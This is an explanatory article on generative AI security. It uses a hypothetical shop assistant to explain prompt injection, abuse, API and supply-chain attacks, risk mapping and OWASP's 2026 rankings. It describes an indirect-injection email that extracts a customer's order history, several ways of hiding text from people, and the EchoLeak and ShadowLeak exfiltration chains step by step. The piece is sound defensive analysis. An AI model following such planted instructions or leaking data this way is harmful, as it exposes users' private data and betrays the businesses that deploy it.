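# Security risks of generative AI applications: prompt injection, abuse, API attacks and supply-chain attacks

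## What a generative AI application is and how its security differs

A generative AI application is a product that sends inputs to a generative model and uses the model's output to answer users or take actions. Chatbots, email assistants and coding tools are examples. Most rely on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and providers bill for the tokens a model reads and writes.

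The company that offers a generative AI application has usually not built the underlying model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and develop the application. A weakness in one popular model can therefore affect many products, and developers add further weaknesses when they connect each product to private data and to functions that take real-world actions.

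Attacks on these products fall roughly into four kinds: prompt injection, abuse of functions the product permits, attacks through the API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model or an application), and compromise of the models, data, packages and plugins that go into the product. Following a single request from start to finish helps show where each kind of attack enters.

### One request through a support assistant

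Suppose an online shop for kitchen goods has an AI support assistant. The assistant reads the shop's help pages and the emails customers send to the support address. It can look up orders, issue refunds of up to £50 and send email. A customer logs in and writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

Her browser sends the message to the shop's application through the shop's own API. The application is ordinary software that first assembles the context, meaning all the input the model receives for one response. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions: be polite, refund no more than £50, never discuss another customer's order. It then describes the tools, which are functions the model can call through the application, followed by the conversation so far. The application also searches the help pages for passages about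 damaged goods and adds the best matches. Fetching documents when a question arrives and adding them to the context is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The application then sends the whole context to the model provider through a second API, along with a secret key that identifies the account to bill. The model returns tokens, which can form a tool request instead of a reply to the customer. Here they request the order-lookup tool. The application's code, not the model, runs the lookup by querying the orders database. It then appends the result to the context and calls the model again. On the second pass the model requests a £32 refund, on the third it requests a confirmation email, and on the fourth it writes its answer. An agent is an application that works in this loop, with the model repeatedly choosing tools, reading the results and deciding the next step.

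Finally, the shop's web page displays the answer and, if the developers allow formatting, turns parts of it into links and images. When a browser fetches an image, it sends the image's full address to a server. An attacker who gets the model to write private data into the address of an image on the attacker's server can therefore collect that data. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

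At night, the assistant also processes the support inbox with the same tools. Anyone who knows the support address can therefore send text to the model without an account or an order.

### Instructions and data in one channel

The model reads its context as one run of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and ‖ means that the application joins the two strings end to end. Nothing prevents an adversary from putting instructions into d. At the shop, d includes the kettle complaint, the help pages, the order record and every email in the inbox. Suppose one email includes an instruction to refund some other order, placed below an ordinary question about delivery. The developer meant the email as material to answer, but the model receives the instruction in the same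 form as the shop's refund policy and may act on it.

Model developers try to rank the sources by authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the ranking in several vendors' documents, from highest to lowest: the model trainer's hard rules, the platform's and the developer's prompts, the user's message, and finally retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and tool output, which have no authority at all. Under this ranking, an email cannot authorise a refund. The ranking describes how vendors want a model to behave. Training makes that behaviour more likely, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

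Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Suppose the shop's website lets customers search their orders, and its code builds the database command by pasting whatever the customer types into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A customer can type punctuation that ends the search term early, followed by more SQL, which the database then runs as part of the command. This can let an attacker read or change the entire database.

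Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The application first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the search term, and the database fixes the command's structure. The application then supplies the term, which the database treats only as a value to search for, whatever characters it contains. The defence therefore doesn't depend on anyone recognising malicious search terms.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same approach is hard to apply to a language model because natural language has no formal grammar. SQL does, so a parser can tell code from data. In natural language, the same words, "Refund this order", are a rule when the developer writes them, a request when a customer does, and a quotation when they appear in a complaint about a previous agent.

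The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the fullest version of this argument, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns that security staff who know web applications tend to assume the two problems are alike and look for the same type of fix. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query, so a defence can enforce the difference. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no such difference to enforce. David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve it, and the line can work because the score depends on all the text the model has read. Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions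 and markers around untrusted text may lower the odds of a successful attack, but they do not make the model separate instructions from data.

David C therefore compares the model to a confused deputy, a component with high privileges that an attacker with low privileges tricks into acting for them. At the shop, the stranger who writes the email needs the assistant because only the assistant can issue refunds. Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so they have to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

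The argument that prompt injection may never have a complete fix is based on how the models work, and measurements also support it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that tests of current models find no usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reliably creates one. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement among specialists that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it, and OpenAI has publicly taken the same position.

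There is an attempt at a proof as well. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

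P = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two distributions of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98 the observer still guesses wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those cases. Some overlap is certain for single tokens, because the word "the" enters the model as the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the distributions also overlap in the deeper layers, where the model has combined each token with its surroundings.

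Their list of designs to which the result does not apply is more useful to a defender. Two would need a new kind of model: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or an attention mechanism (the part of the model that lets tokens influence one another) that prevents untrusted text from affecting control decisions. The third, a check outside the model, is available to any shop today. For example, if the refund function's code rejects every sum above £50, no email can make it refund £500.

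Even a complete fix for prompt injection would leave other security problems. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that web applications still had to solve authentication and access control after parameterised queries had dealt with SQL injection. Similarly, if the shop's order-lookup tool returns any order to any customer who gives its number, it leaks private data without any injection.

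### The contrast with predictive AI

Early research on attacking machine learning focused on predictive AI, meaning models that assign an input to a category or estimate a number. The typical attack on such a model in use is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model gives it the wrong label. In a well-known case, researchers made a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The shop's spam filter is also a predictive model, and an attacker who evades it only gets an email marked "not spam".

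Once the assistant reads it, the same email can do far more, and might lead to a false answer to a customer, a refund, a message to a stranger or a leaked order history. No list made in advance will cover every bad outcome. Vassilev and colleagues describe applications that place model output on a web page or turn it into a command that runs without human supervision. They also describe agents that feed the results back into the next context, so one manipulated step can affect later ones.

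The danger of a given text thus depends on the system around the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Testing the model alone will not show how dangerous a text is in the full application.

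However, generative AI shares many security risks with the older field of predictive AI. In both, attackers can tamper with training data or steal information about a model. Attacks on predictive models can also do more harm than causing a single wrong label.

### What an attacker may control

In the 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers on generative systems by what they control. Applied to the shop, the four capabilities look like this:

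| The attacker controls | At the shop | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | A customer types messages to the assistant | Direct prompt injection; extraction of the system prompt or of details about the model |
| Resources the model reads | A stranger emails the support address, or someone edits a help page | Indirect prompt injection |
| Training data | Someone plants text on websites from which the model's developer gathers data | Data poisoning |
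| The model | The shop downloads a model whose parameters a stranger has altered | Model poisoning, including backdoors |

Data poisoning means altering training or retrieval data so that a system behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden model behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present.

The first two rows deserve attention first at a shop like this one, because its business requires it to accept messages from strangers. Those attackers don't need inside knowledge. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows roughly what kind of system prompt an application has, but doesn't know its wording and cannot see inside the model.

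The list has gaps. The 2024 edition of the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), included control of source code, including third-party libraries, which the 2025 edition replaced with control of the model. An organisation that installs third-party packages should consider both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add the insider, who has privileged access to logs, prompts or deployment settings. They also stress that attackers combine positions: someone might begin as an ordinary user, plant text on a public web page, wait for an agent to retrieve it and use the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

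### The four kinds of attack

Prompt injection places text in the model's context to override the developer's or user's instructions. It is direct when it comes from the application's own user, and indirect when a third party plants it in content that the application reads for its user. A direct injection can harm the business running the application, as when a customer talks a shop's assistant into an undeserved refund, whereas an indirect injection often harms the user the assistant is working for. The security organisation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to generative AI applications, and confirmed exploits have used it against commercial products.

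A jailbreak is a direct prompt meant to make a model produce output it is restricted from producing, such as instructions for a weapon. People often use the word as a synonym for prompt injection, but the distinction is useful. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of a support bot that an attacker forces to recommend a competitor. Safety training doesn't forbid recommending a competitor, so this injection breaks only the application's rules. A forbidden request to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak, but there are no application instructions for it to override. Usage varies, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow jailbreaking to count as a subclass or a goal of prompt injection.

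An attacker can abuse permitted functions without overriding the application's instructions, by using the application much as its developers built it but for purposes they did not intend. For example, a fraudster with a dozen accounts could claim £49 refunds on kettles that arrived intact. A student could have the shop's assistant write essays at the shop's expense if the system prompt doesn't forbid it.

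API attacks target the interface and the accounts behind it. An attacker might run up charges on a stolen key, flood the assistant with requests that take a lot of computation, ask for another customer's records, or send thousands of ordinary-looking queries to learn about the model or its data.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component such as a model, dataset, software package or plugin before the shop installs it. AI products have the dependencies of ordinary software, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and also rely on third-party data and models.

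The four categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Prompt injection is a mechanism, abuse is a purpose, an API is a way in, and the supply chain is where the tampering took place. Suppose an attacker compromises the plugin that copies help pages into the shop's search index. The plugin adds a page containing an instruction, the assistant retrieves the page, and it starts emailing customers a link to a fake returns site. This is a supply-chain attack, an indirect prompt injection and an abuse of the email tool. Each label corresponds to a different way the shop could have stopped the attack: vetting the plugin, treating retrieved pages as untrusted, or restricting what the email tool may send.

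### From "abuse violations" to "misuse enablement"

NIST has changed its vocabulary for abuse between editions, which can confuse people who read both. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues added a fourth attacker goal, "abuse violations", to the traditional three of disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. In an abuse violation, an attacker repurposes a system's intended use to achieve the attacker's own objectives. This broad category included hate speech and help with cyberattacks, as well as fraud, malware, manipulation and phishing under indirect prompt injection. But NIST used the term inconsistently from the start. Its news release announcing the 2024 edition described abuse attacks more narrowly, as planting incorrect information in a web page or document that an AI system then absorbs.

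The 2025 edition replaces the category with "misuse enablement", in which an attacker deliberately circumvents the owner's technical restrictions on how a system is used. Vassilev and colleagues count both safety training and system prompts as such restrictions. Some of the old category's contents moved elsewhere. For example, using indirect injection to send users to fake login pages or malware is now classed as an integrity violation.

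An example from the shop shows how the two terms differ. The developers deliberately let the assistant email a copy of a conversation to any address a customer supplies. A fraudster types a message that looks like a notice of an unpaid delivery fee, includes a link, and asks the assistant to send the copy to someone else. The victim receives a phishing email from the shop's genuine address. Under the 2024 definition this is an abuse violation, because the fraudster has used an intended function for their own ends. It is not misuse enablement, because the shop had set no restriction for the fraudster to circumvent.

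If the shop adds a line to the system prompt that allows copies to go only to the address on the customer's account, and the fraudster persuades the model to ignore it, the victim gets the same email, but the attack now fits the 2025 term. A security team that tests only whether outsiders can break its rules would catch this version but not the first.

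## Mapping an application and ranking its risks

Before choosing defences, the shop needs to know who can give the model text and what harm that text could cause. It can find out by making five lists: every source of text the model reads, everyone who can write to each source, every action the model can trigger, every secret within reach, and every component that an outside party makes or runs. The shop can then connect the lists to trace the paths from an untrusted writer to a harmful action.

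### A map of the support assistant

The application can act through its three tools, which handle order lookups, refunds and email, and through replies that can contain links and images. Each step also costs the shop money, so a runaway task is itself a harm. Because all text ends up in the same context, text from any source could trigger almost any of these actions.

Listing who can write to each source takes more care, because some sources that look internal contain text from outsiders. The order records come from the shop's own database, but customers fill in the delivery notes. Staff write the help pages, but whoever controls the plugin that copies the pages into the search index can also change them.

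Secrets such as order histories and customers' addresses pass through the context. The key to the model provider's API and the database password belong in the application's own code or settings, where the model never reads them, but a developer might paste a password into the system prompt to get a tool working. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a widely used list of risks, advises against relying on the system prompt staying hidden. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that developers should assume attackers can discover everything in the context, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents.

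In the table below, "PATH" marks each route from an untrusted writer to a harmful action. The model provider is an outside component in every row because it receives the whole context.

| Text the model reads | Who can write to it | Other outside components | Secrets within reach | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The shop's developers | None | Refund rules, tool details | None while the developers' accounts are secure |
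| Chat messages | Any logged-in customer | Payment and email services | The customer's own orders; other people's if the lookup tool doesn't check who owns an order | PATH: customer → undeserved refund. PATH: customer → phishing email from the shop's address |
| Support emails | Anyone who knows the address | Email service | Every order the lookup tool can return | PATH: stranger → refunds. PATH: stranger → order histories emailed out |
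| Help pages | Staff, and whoever controls the copying plugin | Plugin, search index | The orders and address of the customer asking | PATH: plugin attacker → link to a fake returns site. PATH: plugin attacker → customer's address leaked through an image link |
| Order records | The shop's systems, and customers through delivery notes | Database software | The order the assistant has looked up | PATH: customer → refund prompted by a delivery note |
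| Results from the payment and email tools | The companies that run those services | The services themselves | Payment and contact details | PATH: attacker inside a service → further refunds or emails |

The support inbox needs particular attention. When a customer chats, the application knows who has logged in and can limit the lookup tool to her orders, but when it handles the inbox at night, nobody has logged in. It could match the sender's address to an account, but attackers can forge sender addresses, so a match is weak evidence of who sent the email.

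The map also goes out of date quickly. If the shop adds a tool that changes delivery addresses, every source marked "PATH" could trigger it, and its results become another source of text.

### Ranking the paths

The shop cannot close all these paths at once, so it has to rank them by reach, damage and reversibility. Reach is how many people could start the attack and how many one successful attack would harm. Damage is the worst plausible result. Reversibility depends on how soon the shop would notice and whether it could then undo the harm.

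Anyone can email the support inbox and try to trick the assistant into giving a refund. One £50 refund obtained this way does little damage, but 200 in a night would cost the shop £10,000. The shop would probably notice the next morning and might recover some of the money. An email could also trick the assistant into sending customers' order histories to a stranger. This risk ranks above the refunds because the shop cannot get the names and addresses back.

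Planting the link to a fake returns site ranks second. Fewer people could do it, because they would first have to compromise the plugin, but a single compromise would put the link in front of every customer who asks about returns, and some would type in their card details. A logged-in customer talking the assistant into an undeserved refund ranks near the bottom, because the shop knows who the customer is and loses at most £50 each time.

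Multiplying the ratings into one score can hide these differences. Suppose the shop rates each property from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. A path that anyone can start but the shop can easily undo might score 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, the same as a path that few people can start but nobody can undo (2 × 5 × 5). Looking at the irreversible harms first, and using the other two ratings to order them, is safer.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the industry relies too much on approval steps to secure agents and should concentrate on noticing failures quickly and correcting them. That could work for refunds, which the shop can total every hour, but it would not help with leaked addresses, because the shop cannot undo a leak however quickly it notices.

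A diagram in OWASP's 2026 list, described in DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains the ways in: prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoned data or models. The middle ring contains conditions that make an attack worse, such as giving the model more power than it needs. At the centre are the final harms: leaked data, runaway consumption and misinformation. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language guide to the list, notes that attacks move inwards and advises defenders to plan outwards from the harm they can least tolerate. The shop would start with leaked order histories and find every row of its map that could lead to them.

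### What the provider does and what the shop must do

Only the model provider can train the model to resist planted instructions. It also secures the servers that run the model and issues the keys that identify its customers. The shop chooses which text enters the context, which tools the model can use, which actions each tool's code blocks, and how the web page displays a reply. The provider cannot know that a refund above £50 is wrong, or that one shopper must not see another's order.

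The provider and the shop share some duties. The shop has to store its key safely and report any theft so that the provider can revoke the key. Both have to watch for attacks, because the provider may notice a pattern across many customers, but only the shop can see that its refunds have suddenly doubled. If the shop downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, it also takes over most of the provider's operating duties.

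The shop should not rely only on the provider's defenses. Steve Wilson, founder of the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that providers keep making their models harder to manipulate, but attackers' techniques are improving faster. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, argued that builders should therefore spend less on hardening inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach.

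### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

A company can compare its own map with what has gone wrong elsewhere. The best-known ranking of risks across the field is OWASP's list, and OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of specialists with developing the latest edition, published in August 2026. Earlier editions depended on practitioners' votes. This time the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, the project then built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and excluded the 1,075 records, about 14%, that lacked enough detail to sort, leaving 6,639.

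The vote carried 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. The project leads, as Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports, did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who do the work. If both kinds of evidence gave each risk a score from 0 to 100, the combined score would be

S = 0.75 × V + 0.25 × I

where V is the score from the vote and I the score from incidents. On this illustrative scale, a risk with the top vote and no incidents at all would score 75. A rival with the highest possible incident score would need more than 66 from the voters to beat it. The incident data can therefore move a risk up or down a few places, but a strong vote is hard to overturn.

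Voters ranked prompt injection first and it stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh. The vote and the incident data agreed much more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. OWASP uses this term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs.

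The list covers models used as components inside an application. Help Net Security notes that OWASP's separate list for agents applies once a model can call tools and keep memory between sessions. The shop's assistant issues refunds and sends email, so its security team should read both lists.

### Why so few recorded incidents involve prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents in public databases to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to block these attacks, so fewer succeed and get recorded. The count would then understate the risk. Alternatively, specialists may overrate prompt injection because it is the field's oldest and most famous problem.

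Both explanations predict a low count, so the count is not evidence for one over the other. Telling them apart would require records of blocked attempts, or a comparison of similar applications with and without defences. OWASP's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's view that attackers are improving faster than models. If Wilson is right, defended companies should be suffering more successful attacks, unless limits outside the model are keeping those attacks from doing much harm.

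The rival explanation has some support. A vote measures what practitioners worry about, which can differ from what happens, and the result for misinformation suggests that they do misjudge some risks. However, the incident record is also biased. A customer who receives a wrong answer may notice and complain, while one whose address leaks through an invisible image may never find out. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in widely installed software, so an attack on one shop's private assistant would usually not appear in them. Incident counts also leave out the attacks that companies stopped.

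The way people label incidents may matter as well, and a study of security advisories gives a reason to suspect it.

### What security advisories add

A security advisory is a public notice of a software flaw. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related products. They found 295, covering 133 packages. After reading each package's documentation, they judged that 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models and another 16 often supported such systems. These 100 packages accounted for 260 of the advisories.

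The researchers first counted the standard weakness codes in all 295 advisories. The most common was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, with 24 cases. Command injection, a similar flaw involving system commands, and unsafe deserialisation had 22 each. In unsafe deserialisation, a program rebuilds an object from stored data without checking it, which can allow code hidden in the data to run. All three flaws are older than language models, and the researchers found no new class of coding error specific to these models.

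Two of the researchers then independently labelled a random 100 of the 260 advisories with categories from OWASP's 2025 list, giving an advisory several labels where needed. Their agreement before discussion was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows the results beside OWASP's rankings.

| Risk | OWASP rank, 2025 | OWASP rank, 2026 | Advisories out of 100 |
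|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use and cost) | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index behind RAG) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
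| Improper output handling (using model output without checking it) | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Prompt injection ranks third here, although it would have fallen out of the top ten based on OWASP's incident data. Giving advisories more than one label may explain part of the gap. Ten of the 18 prompt injection advisories also involved excessive agency, and ten involved improper output handling. In one case, an attacker's prompt shaped the input to a tool, the software failed to check that input, and the tool passed it on for execution. The weakness codes most often attached to prompt injection were those for command injection and cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident only one label, they could have filed many prompt injections under other risks.

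The advisories, together with the tests showing that models do not reliably separate instructions from data, make the claim that prompt injection is overrated look weak. They don't confirm the defence effect, because they contain no information about how much effort went into defence. An advisory also doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw.

Supply chain ranks first partly because the sample consists of packages that other developers install, so a flaw in one readily becomes a supply-chain problem for its users. The figure for misinformation is probably zero because people rarely file security advisories about wrong answers. Shifat and colleagues also warn that their keyword search could have missed relevant advisories and that they could study only disclosed flaws.

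The study gives the shop a reason to include ordinary software flaws in its map, alongside attacks on the model. About two-thirds of the advisories had a high or critical severity rating, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data. GitHub's advisories have no field that shows whether a language model is involved, so searching them for "prompt injection" would miss many relevant flaws. The shop should search for the name and version of every package on its map.

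## Tracing how prompt injection reaches an application

The path the shop ranked highest starts with an email to the support inbox and ends with a stranger obtaining a customer's order history. An attack along this path has five steps, all of which must succeed: someone plants text, the application adds the text to the context, the model treats it as an instruction, the application carries out an action, and the attacker collects the result.

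### From a stranger's email to a customer's address

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle complains online and posts a photo of the packing slip, which shows her order number. A man who wants to find out where she lives writes to the support address. His email opens with an ordinary question about delivery times. Further down, he adds a paragraph worded like a note from the shop's staff, asking whoever handles the message to look up her order and include the full record in the reply. The email contains no malware or suspicious link for a spam filter to catch.

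That night the application adds the email to the context, as it does with every unread message. Neither the victim nor the shop's staff have to do anything. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise notes that an indirect injection may work without direct input from a user. This step is harder on some other routes. The application adds a help page only when the page matches a customer's question, so an attacker who plants text there must also guess what customers will ask.

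The model then predicts its next tokens from the whole context. The system prompt contains an instruction never to discuss another customer's order, and the model may well refuse. But the shop cannot tell the model to ignore requests in emails, because handling customers' requests is the assistant's job. The model has to distinguish a customer asking about her own order from a stranger asking about it, and an email contains no reliable proof of who sent it. The man can also keep trying with different wording. If one email in a hundred worked and the attempts were independent, 300 emails would give him about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

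If the model complies, it requests the order-lookup tool with her order number, and the application runs the query using the shop's database access. The application then adds her name, address and purchases to the context. On the next pass, the model requests the email tool, and the application sends the man her details along with an answer about delivery times.

The logs would show an order lookup followed by a reply, which is what the assistant does all night. The man now has her address. A fraudster who did the same with hundreds of order numbers could send each customer a phishing email with the right product, price and delivery date, making it much more convincing.

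### What each variant requires

A direct injection requires only access to the chat window, which at the shop means a customer account. The attacker sees each reply at once and can adjust the wording until the injection works. However, the tools may limit what the attacker gains. If the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, hijacking the chat will not expose other customers' orders. It might still produce an undeserved refund or reveal the system prompt.

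To plant text in a web page or document, an attacker needs a place to write and an application that reads it. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, catalogues ways to hide such text from people. Attackers shrink it to zero size, match its colour to the background, move it off the screen or put it in parts of the page's code that browsers don't display. Software that extracts text from the page may still pass it to the model. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares such attacks to cross-site scripting, because in both cases content from an untrusted source can expose a user's private data.

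An attacker can inject a prompt without controlling the page. Unit 42 describes a method in which the attacker puts instructions after the # sign in a link to a legitimate website. Browsers don't send that part of the address to the website, so the site's owner cannot see the attack. The attack works only if the victim opens the link in a browser with an AI assistant that reads the full address.

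Instructions can also arrive in a picture. The shop invites customers to send photos of damaged goods, and a model that accepts images can read words in those photos that a filter checking only the email's text would miss. Unit 42 found a scam page that drew its hidden instructions as an image, which some tools convert back into text. Audio would create the same problem if the shop let customers leave voice messages, because spoken instructions would enter the context as a transcript or as sound. An attacker with a copy of the model could also calculate slight changes to a photo or recording that steer the model without a person noticing. This attack resembles evasion of predictive AI and takes far more skill than writing words on a picture.

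Some assistants save notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences, and add them to later contexts. If an injection causes the model to save an instruction as a note, the instruction can outlast the email or page that carried it. The shop's assistant currently has no such memory. If the developers added one, a stranger's email could plant a note on the kettle customer's record, and the model would read it the next time she opened the chat, even if the email had been deleted. This attack requires the model to be able to write to memory while reading untrusted text.

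### Where jailbreaking fits in

Attackers often combine injection with jailbreaking, which targets the model's own restrictions rather than the application's instructions. Unit 42 classifies the injections it finds by how the attacker places the text and separately by "jailbreak method", the wording or encoding meant to get past safeguards. In 85.2% of cases, the method was social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or presenting the request as a security update.

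The email about the kettle order doesn't need a jailbreak, because the assistant is supposed to look up orders and reply to customers. A provider could make its model refuse every request for weapon instructions and still leave the shop exposed to this attack.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy reflects a similar division. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection as a way to cause misuse violations. They list indirect prompt injection under attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, but not under misuse. This fits the usual case of misuse, in which the person who wants forbidden output types the prompt.

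### From the first demonstrations to attacks on products

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recounts that Perez and Ribeiro distinguished two types, also in 2022. Goal hijacking makes the model perform a different task, and prompt leaking extracts its hidden instructions. In both, the attacker typed the input.

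In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection. They hid instructions in a web page, and a chatbot that read the page followed them instead of its own rules. This meant an attacker no longer needed access to the conversation. Their targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which the public was already using.

Researchers then applied the method to assistants with access to private data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. A year later, another team found a way to extract data without a click.

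### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, built a working attack on Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

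The attack began with one long email. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injections before they reached the model. The researchers evaded it by wording their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot.

For the attack to work, Copilot also had to retrieve the email in response to an employee's question. Copilot looks for material that matches the question, and such retrieval systems often split long documents into passages and match each separately. The researchers therefore divided the email into sections on common workplace topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. When an employee later asked about one of these topics, Copilot could retrieve the email alongside confidential company documents.

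The instructions told the model to choose the most sensitive information in the context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common style of Markdown, a simple formatting language, with the address on a separate line from the link's text. At this stage, the attack still required the employee to click the link.

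The researchers then had the model produce an image instead of a link, because browsers fetch images automatically. The Copilot page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list. The team therefore looked for an approved site that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation. They then found a service in Microsoft Teams that did not require this. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

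Finally, the email contained an instruction telling its recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. At most, the employee might have seen a broken image.

Aim calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, although they had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context. Anything else in the context could leak, including the chat history and retrieved files. To Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

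Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content. This closes the route the data took, but a model could still follow instructions in an email.

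Nobody is known to have been harmed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not exploited the flaw, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft's statement is better evidence than a lack of complaints would be, because the data would have passed through the company's own Teams service, while victims had almost nothing to notice.

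Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. That wording could mislead, because only researchers are known to have run the attack. It was also less new than "first" suggests, since Willison (2025), commenting on Aim's article, describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The shop's assistant combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, which Willison argues creates the danger in any system.

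Data can also leave without passing through the user's browser. In another demonstration, ShadowLeak, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that security software on the user's computer might not detect the request, because the agent made it from the provider's servers. The shop might similarly miss a leak at night, when its assistant sends emails without any browser open.

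### What people have planted on the open web

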